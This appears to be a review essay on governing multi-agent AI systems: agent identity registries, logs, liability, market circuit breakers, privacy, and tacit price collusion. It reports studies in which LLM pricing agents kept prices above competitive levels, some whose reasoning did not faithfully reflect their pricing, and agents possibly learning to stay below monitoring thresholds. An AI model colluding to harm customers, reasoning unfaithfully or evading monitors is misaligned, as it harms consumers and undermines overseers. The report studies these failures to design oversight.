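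Without that information, Reid and colleagues see two ways for a company to operate in open settings. It can restrict its agent so tightly that a hostile stranger can't do much with it. For example, the insurer might let its intake agent collect the neighbour's documents but leave every decision to a person. The other option is to give the agent more freedom but have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The infrastructure this requires is mostly immature.

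### Identities, registries and shared records

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of agent infrastructure, meaning shared systems outside the agents. Much safety research instead tries to change the agent itself, for example through training. The paper compares changing the agent to driving lessons, and infrastructure to traffic lights. It describes nine kinds of infrastructure, which attribute actions to someone, shape how agents interact, or detect and remedy harm.

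One of the nine is identity binding, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public, just as anyone can write down a number plate but only some authorities can look up the owner. Another is the agent ID, which identifies one running copy of an agent and can hold certified facts about it, such as which tools it can use. Chan and colleagues pointed out that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, while a system for undoing an agent's actions helps even if few others adopt it.

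Several parts of this now exist, at least in limited settings. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant and the banks on both sides can see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time.

China has gone further towards a general system. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains a series of seven national standards, GB/Z 185-2026. Under these standards, a registration service verifies an agent, gives it a unique code and issues credentials that the service can later suspend or revoke. Two agents must check each other's identity before they interact. The standards are only guidance for now. But SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*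 (2026), written for European companies, reports that officials plan to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot tests, so any agent operating in China may then need one.

The Agent Name Service is less centralised. Its *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a system that links an agent to an internet domain name, a certificate and a log where others can check the registration. An agent claiming to act for the plumbing firm could then prove that it was registered under the firm's web address. The published specifications are still drafts.

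The United States is at an earlier stage. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026). Two months later, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), part of a series of posts on agent identity. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that industry groups are also involved, including GLEIF, which runs a system of identifiers for companies, and FIDO, which develops login standards.

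Reid and colleagues think the technical standards for digital credentials are mature but an issuer that everyone trusts is still missing. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing security certificates automatically and for free. No organisation does this for agents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult if no central service is in contact with everyone who might check it. Credentials that expire quickly avoid this problem, but they are poorly suited to long-running agents.

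Agents are also harder to identify than people because they can be copied, split or merged. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) argue that an ID system has to track an agent's ancestry and work whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. If the neighbour's agent makes ten copies of itself, for example, the insurer needs to know whether they all have the same owner and are all authorised to settle the claim.

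In the arrangement that Reid and colleagues describe, each company signs the record of what its own agents did, and shared identities let an investigator join these records. If the plumbing firm has signed an entry that reads "quote sent, 4,000", it can't later claim to have sent a bill. The entry could still be false, because a signature only shows that the firm vouched for it.

Incident reports could warn companies that weren't involved. Existing public databases mostly contain harms that have already become public, and Reid and colleagues expect companies to keep quiet about the rest to protect their reputations. If the repair platform required its members to report incidents, other insurers could learn about the two meanings of "final" before the confusion cost them money.

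### Five actions and who could take them

In their 2026 memo, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution group such measures under five actions: identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise. The foundation then held a seminar that September, partly to discuss who is best placed to carry out each one. The table gives a plausible division of the work, based mainly on what Reid and colleagues think each party can do.

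| Action | Under a shared agreement | Between strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Identify: give agents IDs and keep registries | The platform operator issues IDs and checks who is behind each agent | A standards body, probably with government funding |
| Evaluate: test how agents behave with other agents | Members test their agents together in an environment that the operator provides | Each company, using hostile agents that it builds itself |
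| Monitor: watch continuously and contain problems automatically | The operator watches for patterns across members and can pause agents | Each company can limit only its own agents, and nobody watches the whole |
| Report: share incidents before they spread | Members report to the operator and to one another | Companies that volunteer, or a regulator that requires reports |
| Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing rules | The operator sets penalties, and the contract states who pays | Legislators and courts, along with insurers and large buyers |

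The biggest gap in monitoring is between strangers, because no platform operator is there to watch their agents. Even on a platform, members don't always want monitoring to work. For example, companies benefit when their pricing agents settle on a high price, at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues therefore think the agreement has to make monitoring compulsory. If the platform's operator earns a commission on each sale, it may also gain from high prices, so a competition authority would probably need access to the data too.

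National registries also have limited reach, since the neighbour's agent could be running in any country. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) suggests the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a starting point for international agreements modelled on the law of the sea.

### Harm from a combination nobody chose

Suppose the insurer starts using an orchestrator that finds outside specialists as needed. For the damaged ceiling, it picks one company's inspection agent and another company's repair-planning agent. The inspection agent reports that the ceiling is "dry", referring only to the surface. The planning agent treats the ceiling as dry all the way through and recommends painting over it. Mould spreads, and the neighbour faces a $20,000 bill. Each agent did roughly what its developer intended, and no person chose to combine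 the three.

In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argues that existing law fits such cases poorly. The component parts doctrine deals with makers of parts that go into someone else's product, and it assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer had "assembled" a product from parts the developer never selected.

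Under another doctrine, respondeat superior, employers are liable for what their employees do at work. Srinivasan argues that the doctrine fails when agents delegate to other companies' agents, because no principal authorised what the last agent did. That may slightly overstate the problem, since employers can be liable for acts that were part of the job even if they never authorised them. But a court would still have to decide who the planning agent was working for.

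The rules on joint tortfeasors (several parties who contribute to one harm) seem to fit better. To apply them, a court needs evidence of what each party contributed. Without a record of the handoffs, the neighbour couldn't show that the word "dry" had changed meaning between one agent and the other.

Newer laws solve only part of the problem. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Read plainly, this removes that defence for all the companies involved, but it doesn't settle how to divide the 20,000 dollars among them. Srinivasan writes that under the EU's AI Act, responsibility can be spread among the providers of models, systems and tools and the company that deploys them, none of which can see the whole chain.

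Srinivasan proposes compulsory logs at every handoff, a standard identity that links each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. Those rules could take three forms. Suppose a court finds the developers of the orchestrator, the inspection agent and the planning agent 50%, 30% and 20% at fault. With proportional fault, they would owe 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 dollars, and if the planning agent's developer had gone out of business, the neighbour would lose its 4,000. With joint and several liability, the neighbour could collect the full 20,000 from any of the three, and that company could then try to recover the others' shares. The third option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. This would give that developer a strong reason to keep good records, and perhaps to limit which agents its product can pick.

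Better logs can't settle cases in which no single step was decisive, so it helps to decide in advance who will pay. Participants at a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* favoured assigning responsibility for each stage beforehand, for example through strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. Each company could then estimate its risk and insure against it. The policyholder already has a similar arrangement, because the insurer owes the payout under the policy whichever agent made the mistake. The neighbour has no such contract and would gain the most from a clear rule.

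Some lawmakers are considering a more radical answer, letting agents, or companies run by agents, sue and be sued. Hadfield and colleagues mention a bill before Argentina's Congress and a proposal in Delaware for an "Artificial Intelligence Company". They note that this could help people who want to do business with agents by giving them a party to sue for breach of contract. But it could also let a firm escape liability by passing it to an agent. They argue that existing tort, property and corporate law can hold people to account without this change.

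### The comparison with financial markets

The memo draws lessons from financial markets, where regulators have dealt with fast automated interactions for years. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms contributed to a fall that temporarily erased nearly 1 trillion dollars from the value of US shares. Nugteren points out that no individual system malfunctioned. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in an important stock-index contract for five seconds during the fall, and the contract's price soon began to recover. Two years later, US regulators ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which follows orders across brokers and exchanges.

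Both measures would suit a platform with an operator. Reid and colleagues imagine a marketplace, such as one for insurance, where agents shop on behalf of consumers. One seller cuts its price slightly and a huge number of agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response, the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. The operator could see the switching and pause it, or require a delay between an agent's decision and its purchase. It could also keep a record of every order, as the audit trail does for shares.

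The comparison with an exchange is much weaker outside a platform. An exchange can halt trading because trades pass through it and its members have accepted its rules. A failure among agents could spread through tool registries, identity services and several marketplaces at once, and no single operator could stop it. Reid and colleagues note that the operators have no forum to coordinate a halt, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it caused an interruption.

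Exchanges also have a clear signal to watch. US stock markets pause when the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, but there is no comparable number for many agents that book repairs, negotiate and exchange documents. The 7% threshold is public, whereas Reid and colleagues want to keep the triggers for agents secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. Companies would then depend on systems that could stop without warning. That may be acceptable for agents that compare insurance prices, but it would be dangerous for agents that arrange hospital transfers.

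Trading halts also do nothing about harm that builds slowly. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Where only two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit means of communicating. A halt would not have caught this because there was no crash.

### Privacy, trade secrets and surveillance

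A record of everything an agent does can reveal a lot about its owner. The insurer's logs contain medical and bank account details, and a shared registry could show which clinics, lawyers and banks a person's agent had contacted. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that identity checks can also burden ordinary people, who may have to keep proving they aren't agents.

Their main reply is a design from a workshop of 25 specialists in August 2026. An agent's owner registers with a third party, which gives the agent a pseudonymous identifier. The insurer could check that the neighbour's agent has an identifier without learning the neighbour's name. If the payment being settled were larger, the insurer could ask the registry for more, such as proof that the agent has authority to settle the claim. A neutral third party would hold the most sensitive data and release it only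 through due legal process if the agent caused harm.

The design makes false identities harder to spot. Its identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that an agent shows a different one to each party it deals with. This stops companies from combining their records to track a person, but it also stops them from noticing that forty reviewers are one agent. Only the registry could notice this, so it would have to check for such Sybil attacks itself, and everyone would have to trust it to do so.

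Companies have reasons to resist shared logs. If a repairer could read how the insurer's assessment agent reached its decisions, it could work out the highest price the insurer will accept. Each company could instead keep its own log and give the registry only a digital fingerprint of it. If a court later demands the log, it can use the fingerprint to check whether anyone has altered it. But the fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, so it can't help anyone detect a problem while it is happening.

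Live monitoring requires companies to share more. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove, for example, that it has enough money without revealing its balance. They also mention a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data. Fraud is a favourable case, however, because all the banks want to stop it. Companies whose agents are colluding would have much less reason to share patterns that reveal the collusion.

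The hardest objection to a registry that can revoke a dangerous agent's identity is that whoever runs it can also shut out a competitor's agent or a critic's. If every agent needs an identity to do business, this is close to a power to exclude people from the economy. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) warns against leaving control to a few cloud computing centres in the Global North. It argues that others, including governments in the Global South, should help to decide what gets logged, who can search the logs and when agents may operate. It mentions data trusts and oversight boards as ways to share control. These could limit abuse by a company but would probably offer less protection against a government that runs the registry.

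Collecting less data would reduce all of these risks. Hadfield and colleagues want ID requirements to depend on the stakes, much as people need ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They also warn that if the rules for payments are too strict, agents may move to less regulated systems such as cryptocurrencies. The insurer could answer general questions from any agent without asking who is behind it, and require a traceable identity only before paying the neighbour 3,000 dollars.

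## When is the path the wrong thing to oversee?

Identity checks and shared logs help an overseer follow what agents send each other, but agents can coordinate without sending anything. Suppose the insurer and a rival each use an agent to set the price of home insurance. The agents have no message channel or shared files, but every morning each one reads the other company's published prices and then sets its own. If both settle well above the competitive price, customers lose as much as they would if the companies had secretly agreed on those prices.

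Published prices pose the strongest objection to overseeing paths. A published price is a communication path in the broad sense, since one agent's output changes what the other does. But the checks that work on a handoff find nothing wrong, because the price is genuine, it comes from the company named on it, and the company has every right to publish it. An overseer can't close the path either, because customers also need to see the prices.

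### How agents that only see prices can raise them

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a simulated market with two sellers. Each unit costs a seller 1 dollar to make. A seller that raises its price loses some customers to the other seller, while others stop buying altogether. Their demand formula gives these profits per round, in dollars:

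| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 34 | 34 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.93 | 41 | 20 |

The competitive price here is 1.47, the Nash equilibrium, at which neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone. A monopolist owning both sellers would charge 1.93. If both sellers charge 1.93, either can gain 7 dollars for one round by cutting its price to 1.66. But if the other then drops to 1.47 and stays there, the one that cut first will earn about 22 dollars a round instead of 34. A seller that expects this reaction will keep charging 1.93. The threat works without a message because each seller can see the other's price.

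Around 2015, researchers began to discuss whether pricing programs could learn to behave like this, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). The best-known early experiment, by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of how profitable each one is. Pairs of these programs learned to keep prices high. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested programs of this type by forcing one to cut its price. The other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first program lost money overall.

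There was reason to doubt that this would happen in real markets, because Q-learning programs need long, costly training and competitors can exploit them. But language models come already trained, and Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each could read the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or price wars, or that the competitor was a program. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version warned against actions that "undermine profitability", while the other pointed out that lower prices usually lead to more sales. Prices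 ended above the competitive level with both versions, but the first led to higher prices and to total profits close to a monopolist's.

The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. That is small compared with a monopolist's mark-up of 0.93, so a single sentence of this kind explains only part of the high prices. In an August 2026 update to the paper, the researchers report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

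However, the effect varies between models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second version, 29% ended above the competitive price.

How a company connects its agent to the market also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that set one price per round after reading the full record of recent prices, including their rival's, could keep prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that read a summary every 25 rounds and responded with probabilities for different prices moved towards the competitive price.

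Several things changed between these two arrangements, so the experiment doesn't show whether the summary made the difference. It does suggest a use for path controls in markets, where a regulator could limit how much detail a pricing agent receives about its rivals even though the prices are public.

Blocking private messages can also help. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites research in which monitoring the agents and restricting their messages reduced coordination in simulated auctions. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs in which agents that had other ways to communicate used them to collude. Closing those channels removes the easiest way to collude, but agents can still collude through prices.

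### Competition law has the same gap

Competition law is also easier to apply to messages than to prices. If managers at two insurers agree by phone to raise premiums, investigators can look for call records, emails and witnesses. But there may be no agreement to find if each manager just watches the other's prices and follows them upwards. Tran and Yu point out that competition law targets agreements between people, so it may not cover tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without agreeing to.

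*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) says that pricing algorithms make the distinction harder to draw. It also cites Affonso (2026) on a less familiar case, in which a sales platform and its sellers, without any agreement between them, separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents and lose those customers money.

Fish and colleagues quote a 2020 warning by the economist Timo Klein that self-taught collusion may be very hard to prosecute, because a business may not know what strategy its algorithm has learned. They also quote a law firm that advises clients not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, since regulators could treat this as a form of communication. A company that follows this advice removes one path a prosecutor could point to, but its algorithm can still respond to a competitor's prices. Bichler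 and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their results because of its legal meaning.

### Sanctions in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried to prevent collusion with rules for the market as a whole. Their agents took part in Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the market then sets the price. Two firms each made two products, and the price of each product followed the formula

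P = α − Q/β

where Q is the firms' combined output of that product, α is the price when output is zero, and a larger β means that the price falls more slowly as output rises. The study is modelled on an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which α was 100 and β was 2. In one version of that experiment, each firm could make one of the products for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50, and each firm's cheaper product was its rival's more expensive one.

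Firms can collude in this market by dividing it, so that each makes only its cheaper product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore measured how unevenly each firm divided its output between the products, and how far one firm dominated each product. For the second measure, they added the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 if the two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. They compared both measures with their values under normal competition and used the results to place each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). With the costs and demand from Lin and colleagues' experiment, three possible outcomes look like this:

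| Each firm's output (cheaper product, other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (normal competition) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (the most profitable division) | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 (a common result in the earlier experiment) | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |

The measure counts the outcome with 80 and 5 units as severe collusion, even though customers pay less than under normal competition and the firms earn slightly less too. So the tiers show that firms have divided the market, but not that customers are paying more.

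The study had three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts prohibited collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a program outside the agents checked the public record of output for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It could warn a firm, fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, or suspend it for five rounds. Each round, the agents received a notice with their current status and advice on how to recover. The program couldn't change what the agents decided to produce, and it had no messages to read.

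| Condition | Average tier | Runs in tier 3 or 4 | Runs in tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| External rules with sanctions | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sanctions lowered the average tier in every pairing. The written prohibition made little difference overall. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the average tier rose from 2.93 without rules to 3.60 with the prohibition.

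Mixing models didn't reliably prevent the firms from dividing the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient agent has more to gain from ceasing to collude. The two results are compatible, since agents that run on different models may be equally patient.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect of sanctions with a simple condition. Collusion stops being worthwhile if

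pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, S is the cost of that sanction to the firm, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the table of possible outcomes, the most profitable division earns each firm 356 dollars a round more than competition does. Suppose that a firm has a 40% chance of a fine each round. A fine of 35% of its profit would be 630 dollars, or 252 on average, which is too little to deter it. A fine of 75% would be 1,350 dollars, or 540 on average, which is enough.

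The sanctions corrected behaviour as well as deterring it. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so agents often triggered a penalty and then changed course. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the program penalised much the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion. The agents may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing any harder, and the researchers acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds. The notices contained advice as well as threats, so the sanctions may not account for the whole improvement. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) adds that studies of this kind rely on very restricted markets, often with only two agents.

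Garra's pricing experiments suggest the same thing. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents with the first version of the instructions set prices that averaged 0.57 without regulation. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24. A penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge reduced it to 0.08, although the agents only saw their profits fall and never learned the formula. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the competitive level had the largest effect. In all seven runs, prices ended below the competitive price for a market with such a seller. Garra used one model and only seven runs per condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

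The two studies suggest that the right unit to oversee for tacit collusion is the market, with sanctions on each firm's profits. Both interventions worked without any record of messages. But they require authority over all the firms involved, which a platform operator or a regulator might have. The insurer doesn't have it, so it can't fine its rival.

### Better agents

An agent that makes fewer mistakes passes fewer on, whichever path it uses. Both Barrak's and Vaid's experiments showed that the choice of agent can matter a lot. A company can also choose a better agent without anyone else's cooperation, and before it builds a system that needs monitoring.

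The company often can't examine the agent it is choosing. If the insurer buys its fraud-scoring agent from a supplier, it may be able to test the scores but not see the model, the instructions or the other tools the agent uses. It has even less access to a customer's agent, so it may only be able to check what that agent sends.

Full access might not reveal tacit collusion either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the written reasoning of nine models with how they set prices. The most collusive model stated its intention to cooperate, but its reasoning didn't accurately reflect how it reached its prices. The model whose reasoning best reflected its pricing still charged more than the competitive price. Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning can't be the only safeguard.

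Asking the agent is even less reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. A merchant could accept that answer in good faith and still charge collusive prices. Bichler and colleagues also warn that auditors who examine only the model and its prompt will miss the effect of how a company deploys its agent. That warning partly supports better tests of agents, because a tester can include the deployment, but the tester would also have to guess which competitors the agent will face.

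### The coordination layer

In an article on "coordination transparency", Jeremiah Bohr proposes overseeing the interactions between agents as they happen. Bohr argues that existing frameworks apply tools designed for human decisions to outcomes that arise from coordination among machines. Companies then have dashboards that make them seem in control, while the machines continue to coordinate in ways no one can effectively control.

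The proposal has four components: logs of interactions, live monitoring of coordination, intervention hooks and boundary conditions. At the insurer, the logs could record every exchange between its five agents, and a monitor could look for patterns across those exchanges. A hook could let a person pause the payment agent without stopping the others. A boundary condition could forbid the agents from splitting one claim into several payments.

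Checking each path separately can miss problems that only appear across many messages. Suppose the assessment agent approves a 12,000-dollar repair as three payments of 4,000 dollars, each below the 5,000-dollar limit for payments without a signature. Every message passes its own checks, but a monitor that adds up the payments on each claim will detect that the total exceeds the limit.

That example is easy because the insurer knows what to add up. The monitor would face the same false alarms as other detectors when looking for coordination that nobody anticipated, and measures such as Riedl's work poorly on a single group. Coordination transparency also needs interactions to log. It could record that the insurer's pricing agent looked at a rival's prices, but any competitive firm does that, so the record would not by itself show coordination.

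People who build these systems may also need to agree on what transparency involves. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 13 early adopters who both build and use multi-agent systems, describes transparency in such systems as under-defined. A full log might satisfy an auditor but be of little use to a claims handler who needs to know why the agents rejected a claim.

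### Testing the whole system

The insurer could instead run all its agents together and check whether they pay claims correctly. This covers failures caused by a lost warning, a bad combination of agents or a test that nobody ran, and the insurer doesn't have to know in advance which to look for. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents produced worse software than single agents, and they could see this only because they tested the finished product. If the insurer has to choose one test before launch, this is probably the best one.

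It works less well for rare failures. If a fault affects one claim in 2,000, the chance that a test on 1,000 randomly chosen claims includes no affected claim is

(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the insurer would miss the fault about three times in five. To reduce that to one time in twenty, it would need about 6,000 claims. It would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed an agent, and old claims can't show how customers' agents will respond to the new system.

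The insurer still needs records from the agents and paths, because a failed test doesn't show where the fault is. A pass can also be misleading if the task is too narrow. If the pricing agent's task is to maximise the insurer's profit, it will get an excellent score when it has settled on a high price with its rival. In that case the market is the system that needs testing, and the insurer controls only part of it.

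### Holding the organisation responsible

A company can pay compensation, which an agent can't. A rule for the company also stays in force when the company replaces its agents or changes how they communicate. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) makes separate recommendations for companies that build agents and companies that deploy them, and treats auditing, real-time monitoring and steering as the key oversight practices.

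With this approach, regulators don't have to choose technical controls. An insurer that has to pay for its agents' mistakes has a reason to find out whether better handoffs, better agents or more reviewers would prevent the most harm for the money. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

The form of the penalty matters, though. Garra describes a model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually charges. Damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price, because each further price rise increases the damages.

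A company can also be responsible for its agents without having the means to fulfil that responsibility. The merchants that Fish and colleagues describe had no wish to collude and no easy way to notice that their agents were doing so. A small business that rents a pricing agent may have to accept the supplier's settings or stop using it. A court dividing responsibility between several companies would still need records of the handoffs.

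### Judging the outcome

Customers care about what they pay and whether the insurer settles their claims correctly. A regulator that judges outcomes doesn't need to inspect agents or read messages, and companies can't escape the rule by redesigning their systems. Garra's penalty, which depended only on prices, worked this way.

Tran and Yu show that the same outcome can have different causes, which may call for different remedies. They copied a simulated market partway through a run, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared the other agent's response with what it did in the original. If both agents charge 1.81 and one has to drop to 1.63, a rival that also cuts its price is punishing the cut, while a rival that stays at 1.81 is ignoring it.

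Researchers trained small language models to set prices against either an opponent that always copied the agent's last price or one that kept undercutting it. Pairs of identical agents from either kind of training could earn almost the same profits as a monopolist. But agents trained against the copying opponent ignored price cuts, so either agent in a pair could have gained by undercutting the other. Agents trained against the undercutting opponent could match a cut in full, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable. The two kinds of pair would have looked alike in a record of prices and profits.

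A new competitor might be enough to bring down the first pair's prices, whereas the second pair would match a cut. Among models that acted on prompts alone, only one of nine pricing agents punished price cuts. The others that reached high prices mostly followed crude rules, such as anchoring on the currency unit. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one, which also casts some doubt on price wars as the explanation for high prices. Fish and colleagues have evidence that such notes affect an agent's own prices, but that doesn't show that its rival would punish a cut.

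Outcomes are also harder to judge outside a simulation. Researchers who run one know the competitive price because they wrote the demand formula. If home insurance premiums rise by 15% after a year of storms, a regulator has to estimate how much of the increase reflects higher costs. And although an insurer can refund an overcharge, some harms can't be reversed by the time anyone checks the outcome, such as the disclosure of a customer's medical history to a stranger.

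### Matching failures to units

A failure often becomes visible in one unit but can be stopped in another, as with the records agent and the mail agent. The table gives the most promising unit for each purpose. These are judgements, and the experiments support some better than others. For instance, the evidence that a shared record can spread cheating is fairly strong, but nobody has tested sanctions for tacit collusion between language-model agents in a real market.

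| Failure | Example at the insurer | Unit that can see it | Unit that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad handoff | An estimate of 4,000 dollars reaches the assessment agent without the customer's warning | The path, if its record includes the original letter | The path, through required fields and a check against the source |
| Combined permissions | The records agent reads a file and the mail agent sends it to a stranger | The whole system, through a map of what the agents can do together | The agent, through a fixed list of addresses, or the path between the two |
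| Spreading error | A false note about a plumbing firm enters a shared notebook and later agents rely on it | The path, through a log of who wrote and read the note | The path, by withholding the note, and the agent that wrote it |
| Tacit collusion | The insurer's pricing agent and a rival's settle on high premiums | The outcome, across the whole market | The organisation, through penalties that a regulator or platform imposes |
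| Correlated mistakes | Several agents that run on one model misread the same policy term | The whole system, through tests with known answers | The model, by using a different one for some of the agents |
| Diffuse responsibility | Every agent finishes its part and none checks the final payment | The whole system, through a test of the finished work | The organisation, by making one agent or person responsible for the result |
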